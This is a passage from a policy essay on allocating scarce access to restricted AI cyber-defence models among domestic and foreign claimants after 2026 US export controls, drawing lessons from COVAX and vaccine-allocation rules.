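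Every decision should expire unless the decider renews it and gives a current reason. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", which left Anthropic to negotiate without a deadline. If the controls had lasted 14 days unless renewed, Commerce would have had to justify renewing them on 26 June, the day it restored access to about 100 organisations. Two weeks suits an emergency restriction, a month suits a share of capacity, and a year might suit approval of an organisation's security, with checks in between.

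The remaining term is a public record of shares, which lets outsiders check whether the decider followed its own criteria. Suppose the developer in the simplified case, with 10 billion tokens a day, published these figures for a 30-day month:

| Group | Billion tokens requested | Allotted | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 180 | 150 | 60 |
| Infrastructure operators | 60 | 40 | 40 |
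| Software makers | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Open-source maintainers | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 410 | 300 | 200 |

Infrastructure operators and software makers used their full allocations and wanted 80 billion more tokens, while agencies and maintainers left 100 billion unused. The developer could have met all the unmet demand by lending out the unused tokens, and anyone reading the table could ask why it hadn't. Readers couldn't learn this from a list of approved organisations, because every group in the table had access.

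Publishing totals by group also avoids revealing to attackers which organisations lack the best tools. If a group has only one member, its total reveals that member's use. The developer could merge small groups or delay publication by three months, while sending the full figures to the independent body immediately.

Developers could adopt these terms in their contracts now, including an outside arbitrator for appeals. The government could also start publishing its criteria and giving reasons now. But because the June order creates no enforceable rights, claimants would still depend on officials' willingness to follow their own rules. Only Congress can guarantee them an appeal that a later administration can't withdraw.

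## Sharing capacity with claimants in other countries

Even if Congress guaranteed claimants an appeal, the right might not extend to a bank in Frankfurt or a hospital in Nairobi. American companies make the strongest restricted models, so foreign organisations depend on developers they can't regulate and a government they can't vote out. Their access to Mythos expanded until June 2026, stopped in one evening, and was then restored in stages.

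### Foreign access in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent testers, and for defenders who want to repair their own systems. AISI mainly tests. Its ten attempts at a simulated corporate network in April used at most a billion tokens. Other governments learned from the results what the model could do, but the tests didn't let a British hospital scan its own network.

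European defenders had to wait longer. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's first partners. By 20 April several US banks had the model and the rest of the industry was rushing to get it, according to Reuters. Nine days later Michael Theurer, chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, urged European governments to ask Anthropic or Washington for access. He said banks understood the threat but could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying", as Canepa (2026) reports in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*. Japan gained access while the euro zone was still waiting, according to Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*.

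Claudia Buch, the European Central Bank's chief supervisor, wrote to bank chief executives while their banks still had no access to Mythos. Euronext reports that she told them to protect internet-facing systems and repair flaws faster. Banks can do both with ordinary tools, and most break-ins exploit known weaknesses, so they weren't helpless without Mythos. But large US banks were already fixing thousands of flaws, according to Startmag, while European banks had to guess which flaws an attacker with a similar model would find in their code.

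The extension of 2 June partly met the complaint. Anthropic didn't name the 150 or so new organisations, but Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* gives a list of countries from the Financial Times: Britain, eight other European countries, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea. No African or Latin American country is on the list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would also join. European Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco in late May to work out the terms.

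Ten days later, US export controls overrode these plans. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. Some early partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, but ENISA was cut off, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government over the disruption to its Canadian teams. The EU opened talks with the White House to get the models back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

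According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA didn't begin testing Mythos 5 until about September because Anthropic at first restored it only to approved US organisations. ENISA's access was for defensive use only and didn't include the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that AISI also lacked Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's first partners had the whole eight-month lead over downloadable models to prepare, while ENISA had about three months of it.

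Some observers doubt that Washington meant to cut Europe off. According to an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials wanted to fix a safety problem, and export control, which applies to foreigners, was the only tool they had. American users lost both models too, which supports this reading. But it does less to explain why American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while even an allied government's cybersecurity agency waited months.

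Vetted organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's product page lists no restriction by country, which is an improvement on July. But Anthropic reviews its top tier of access with the US government, and in August it described Glasswing's growth as a joint effort with US officials. A Dutch grid operator applying for that tier therefore still needs the US government's goodwill.

### Why a developer might serve home claimants first

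American voters choose the US government, and they would be harmed if a foreign bank's scan delayed a repair to an American power grid. The government also knows more about American claimants and can prosecute those who misuse the model. A developer that vets an organisation abroad may need help from a foreign police force or company register.

Leicht adds a commercial reason. Serving a new foreign user takes up scarce machine time and means complying with another country's laws, so the size of the European market gives Europe less leverage over AI developers than it had over software makers. Leicht expects that the US government may give American firms first claim on American tokens, much as the proposed GAIN Act would have given them first refusal on American chips.

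These arguments support giving home claimants the first tokens, but they are weaker for giving them the last ones. In the earlier example of marginal benefits, the software firm repaired three serious flaws with its fourth billion tokens, while the power company repaired 15 with its first billion. If the power company were Dutch, an American official would have to value a repair at home more than five times as highly as one in the Netherlands to justify keeping the software firm's fourth billion in the United States.

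### Why sharing also protects the home country

Attacks on foreign software can reach American companies within hours. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid malicious code, later named NotPetya, in an update to an accounting program made by a small company in Kyiv. No ranking of American claimants would have included that company. The code spread through the networks of multinational firms and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

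Banks are linked in a similar way. In November 2023 a ransomware attack on the New York brokerage arm of ICBC, a Chinese bank, disrupted trading in US government bonds. Criminals who break into a European bank could reach the American banks that exchange payments with it.

However, widely shared software weakens part of the case for giving tokens to other countries. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a Dutch hospital gets the patch without using any tokens of its own. Tokens given to other countries do the most good when used on software that American partners don't examine, such as a European bank's own payment code or the code in industrial controllers that Germany's Siemens sells to American factories.

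### Revocable access and the limits of sovereignty

The US government's power to stop access gives allies another reason to want a guaranteed share. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) studies this dependence. The June order bound Anthropic itself, so businesses that used its models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, usually with no claim under their contracts. The US government can also restore access selectively and may ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China. Attackers can use downloadable models or stolen accounts, so a country could lose the best tools for defence while its enemies still have similar ones.

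Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. The duplication cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because the developers are private firms that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

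Few countries could build their own leading AI models the way the EU built Galileo. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for training a leading model, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of staying at the frontier grows every year. The EU plans four or five data centres of about that size, but it will import the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly every country but that running one is feasible. For tens of millions of dollars, or at most a few hundred million, a government can buy machines that run a downloadable model for its ministries and infrastructure operators.

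A downloadable model is a much weaker tool for the work that Mythos does. In July the British and US governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe result, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is with the versions that only approved defenders get. Kimi K3 could still sort security alerts, decide which patches to install first and review code, which is most of what an ordinary defender does.

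The US government may interfere with this fallback too, as it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese downloadable models in July. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store copies of the weights and own enough machines to run them. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips working together, so a government would need a data centre to run its stored copy.

Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws at least 25 times as much. Britain is paying for machines to run models, staff to test them and a national model, but it can't buy guaranteed access to American models. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes a strategy for Australia based on a similar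 idea, that a country can protect its sovereignty by managing its dependence on foreign AI instead of trying to end it.

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that export controls on software tend to leak, as US restrictions on encryption did in the 1990s, but answer that controls fail slowly and a country could lose months or years of defence in the meantime. They also expect Washington to use the June method again. Washington's later role in approving customers makes that plausible, though they admit they are generalising from one episode. They concede that a country short of money almost certainly gets more protection per pound from basic security than from training a model.

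### COVAX and the 20% rule

COVAX is the best-known attempt to share a scarce defence among countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine charities, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the world. Rich countries could buy doses through it, and donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries.

COVAX planned to give every country doses in proportion to its population until each had enough for 20% of its people. Planners chose 20% because it would cover health workers, older people and those with serious illnesses in most countries. After that, the WHO would consider how fast the virus was spreading and how fragile each country's health system was. COVAX also planned to hold back about 5% of its doses for refugees and sudden outbreaks.

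The rule was easy to explain and hard to manipulate, since a country can't easily exaggerate its population. It also gave every government a reason to join, because each would get something. But it ignored how much danger each country was in. In June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, which had paid for a share. According to the Associated Press, that was more than twice what it sent to all of Africa that month.

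### The Fair Priority Model

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed an alternative in Science in September 2020. They argued that equal percentages treat countries in very different situations as if they were the same. Their Fair Priority Model ranked countries in three phases by how much harm a dose would prevent.

1. Doses go where each one would save the most years of life, counted against a standard life expectancy that is the same for every country. A death at 40 counts for more than a death at 80, and a life in Malawi counts for as much as a life in Japan.
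2. Doses also go where they would do most to reduce poverty and lost income, as well as deaths.
3. Countries where the virus is spreading fastest come first, so that all can return to normal life.

Suppose two countries each have 10 million people, and a million courses of vaccine arrive. In one country, 10,000 courses would prevent 20 deaths. In the other, which has nearly stopped the virus, the same number would prevent one. Splitting the courses equally would prevent 1,050 deaths, while sending them all to the first country would prevent 2,000.

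The model's weakness is that it needs accurate data. India had officially counted about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, but the WHO later estimated 4.7 million. A ranking based on the official figure would have put India far too low. A country that suppressed the virus through painful lockdowns could also object that the model rewarded countries that hadn't.

Emanuel and others later accepted that governments may put their own residents first, but suggested that a country should start sharing once COVID-19 was no more dangerous to its people than seasonal flu. The equivalent for AI models would be to put home claimants first until their risk of a serious attack fell to what it was before such models existed. That risk would be hard to measure, but the rule would limit home priority, which the June controls did not.

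A developer can use either rule to divide tokens. Suppose it reserves 2 billion tokens a day for three foreign countries and hands them out in blocks of 500 million. Country A has many people and few engineers, country B makes industrial controllers used in factories worldwide, and country C has large banks. The harm figures are in invented units.

| Country | Population | Harm prevented by first, second and third block | Blocks by population | Blocks by preventable harm |
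|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 10, 4, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 30 million | 30, 20, 8 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 30 million | 12, 5, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total harm prevented | | | 56 | 72 |

The harm rule does better because it moves one block from A to B. But A may look safe only because nobody there reports break-ins. If A's first two blocks would in fact prevent 25 and 22 units of harm, the population split prevents 89 units in total and the harm split prevents 87. Population is a worse guide for tokens than for vaccines, because securing a controller made in a small country can protect factories in large ones.

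### What advance purchases and export bans did to COVAX

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until mid-January 2022. By the end of 2021, people around the world had received about 9 billion doses, and COVAX's formula had allocated only about a tenth of them. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

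Rich countries signed vaccine contracts while COVAX was still raising money. Anthony So and Joshua Woo, writing in the BMJ, counted orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020, before any regulator in Europe or America had approved a vaccine. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had ordered 51% of them. Manufacturers filled many of these orders first, so COVAX had to wait even though its formula for allocating doses was fairer.

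National governments then kept doses at home. COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and had expected about 90 million doses from it in March and April 2021. India stopped most exports that March as its own cases surged, and large exports didn't resume until November. Rich allies also withheld doses from each other. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 doses that Australia had already bought.

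Many of the doses that rich countries later donated arrived too close to expiry. Poorer countries turned down more than 100 million in December 2021 alone, according to the UN children's agency, UNICEF. By the time doses were plentiful, some countries lacked the staff and refrigerators to use them. COVAX still delivered nearly 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, and its organisers estimate that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries.

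An allocation formula divides only the supply that reaches the shared pool, and whoever controls production decides how much that is. This problem is worse for restricted models than for vaccines, because Mythos has a single producer under a single government. A foreign reserve would need a contract for capacity before the next shortage, while large American customers are still free to sign theirs. Without one, even a fair formula could apply only to the capacity left over after the developer's home customers had taken theirs.

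Unlike vaccine doses, server time renews every day, so a developer that gives up a foreign reserve in an emergency can restore it the next morning. But nobody can stockpile server time, and the US government can end a foreign claimant's access in the middle of a scan, while India couldn't take back a vaccine dose that had already reached Ghana.

### Four options for restricted models

Foreign claimants need enough capacity and some protection against losing it. The table lists four ways to provide both, with local hosting divided according to whose model runs on the machines.

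| Option | Does it add capacity? | Does it survive a US cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty share | No | Only if Washington honours the treaty |
| Reserve for allies | No | Only if the order exempts allies |
| American model hosted abroad | Yes | No |
| Downloadable model hosted at home | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing patches | It saves tokens | Yes, for patches already delivered |

**Treaty shares.** The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 under which participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines and medicines available to the WHO in an emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Agreeing on a share before the shortage corrects COVAX's main mistake. But governments left the details to an annex, and the United States, which was leaving the WHO, stayed out. A treaty on AI access would need the signature of the country that hosts the developers. Negotiating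 it would probably also take longer than a model like Mythos stays ahead of its rivals.

A developer could set aside a soft reserve for allied agencies. If the reserve were 5% of a capacity of 10 billion tokens a day and ten agencies shared it equally, each would have 50 million tokens a day, enough for one attempt at AISI's corporate network every two days. Glasswing already includes NATO, so a group of countries can be a claimant.

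The reserve would need a promise from Washington as well as from the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. The Pentagon already has arrangements with Britain, Australia and other partners to help each other get priority deliveries from their defence industries. These cover military supplies, so a European bank couldn't use them, but they show that Washington will promise priority to foreigners when it gets priority in return. Europe has something to offer, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. A published rule exempting named allied agencies from the first 14 days of any emergency order would have spared ENISA the abrupt loss in June.

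**Locally hosted capacity.** Leicht proposes that allies offer American companies cheap power for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke its promise, the host country could cut off the electricity and leave the company's data centres idle. If the US government forced the company to break it, American investors would lobby against the order. This is the only option that adds hardware for the strongest models, which addresses the objection that foreigners take Americans' machine time.

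The legal control applies to the model wherever it runs. In June a data centre in Frankfurt would have had to stop serving Mythos at the same time as one in Virginia. Storing the weights abroad also adds a place they could be stolen from, and Leicht warns that many countries haven't begun to secure their data centres. Allies could instead host ordinary Fable traffic, which would free better-guarded American machines for Mythos. But Fable has the same weights as Mythos and would need the same protection, so Anthropic's older models would be safer to send.

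Hosting a downloadable model is the only complete protection against having access cut off. The EU could host one on the secure testing platform that ENISA and the Commission's research centre plan to finish by the end of 2026, so that small member states can share the machines. Techzine describes the platform as part of a European plan for access to advanced models, which suggests that officials would prefer to run restricted models there.

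**Sharing patches instead of tokens.** In August, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from users who can prompt the model directly, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only a patch or a security alert. The company began running Mythos 5 inside its scanning product, Claude Security, and was working with other firms to build it into their defensive tools. It also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software.

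One scan of a shared program can protect every country that uses it, so this option uses the fewest tokens per person protected. Foreign users don't need to be vetted for access to the model, and an export order can't remove a patch that is already installed. This option would have helped many of the poorer countries missing from the June list, provided they could install the updates.

The protection covers only the software somebody chose to scan. A Kenyan payments company whose program nobody in California has heard of gets no protection unless it can submit its own code. Claude Security lets business customers scan code they own, which would address much of Theurer's complaint if European banks can use it on the same terms as American ones. But a bank must then let an American company process a list of its weaknesses, and some banks will refuse. A patch service can't replace direct access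 for those banks, or for power companies whose engineers need to test live control systems, so a guaranteed share of tokens would still matter to them.
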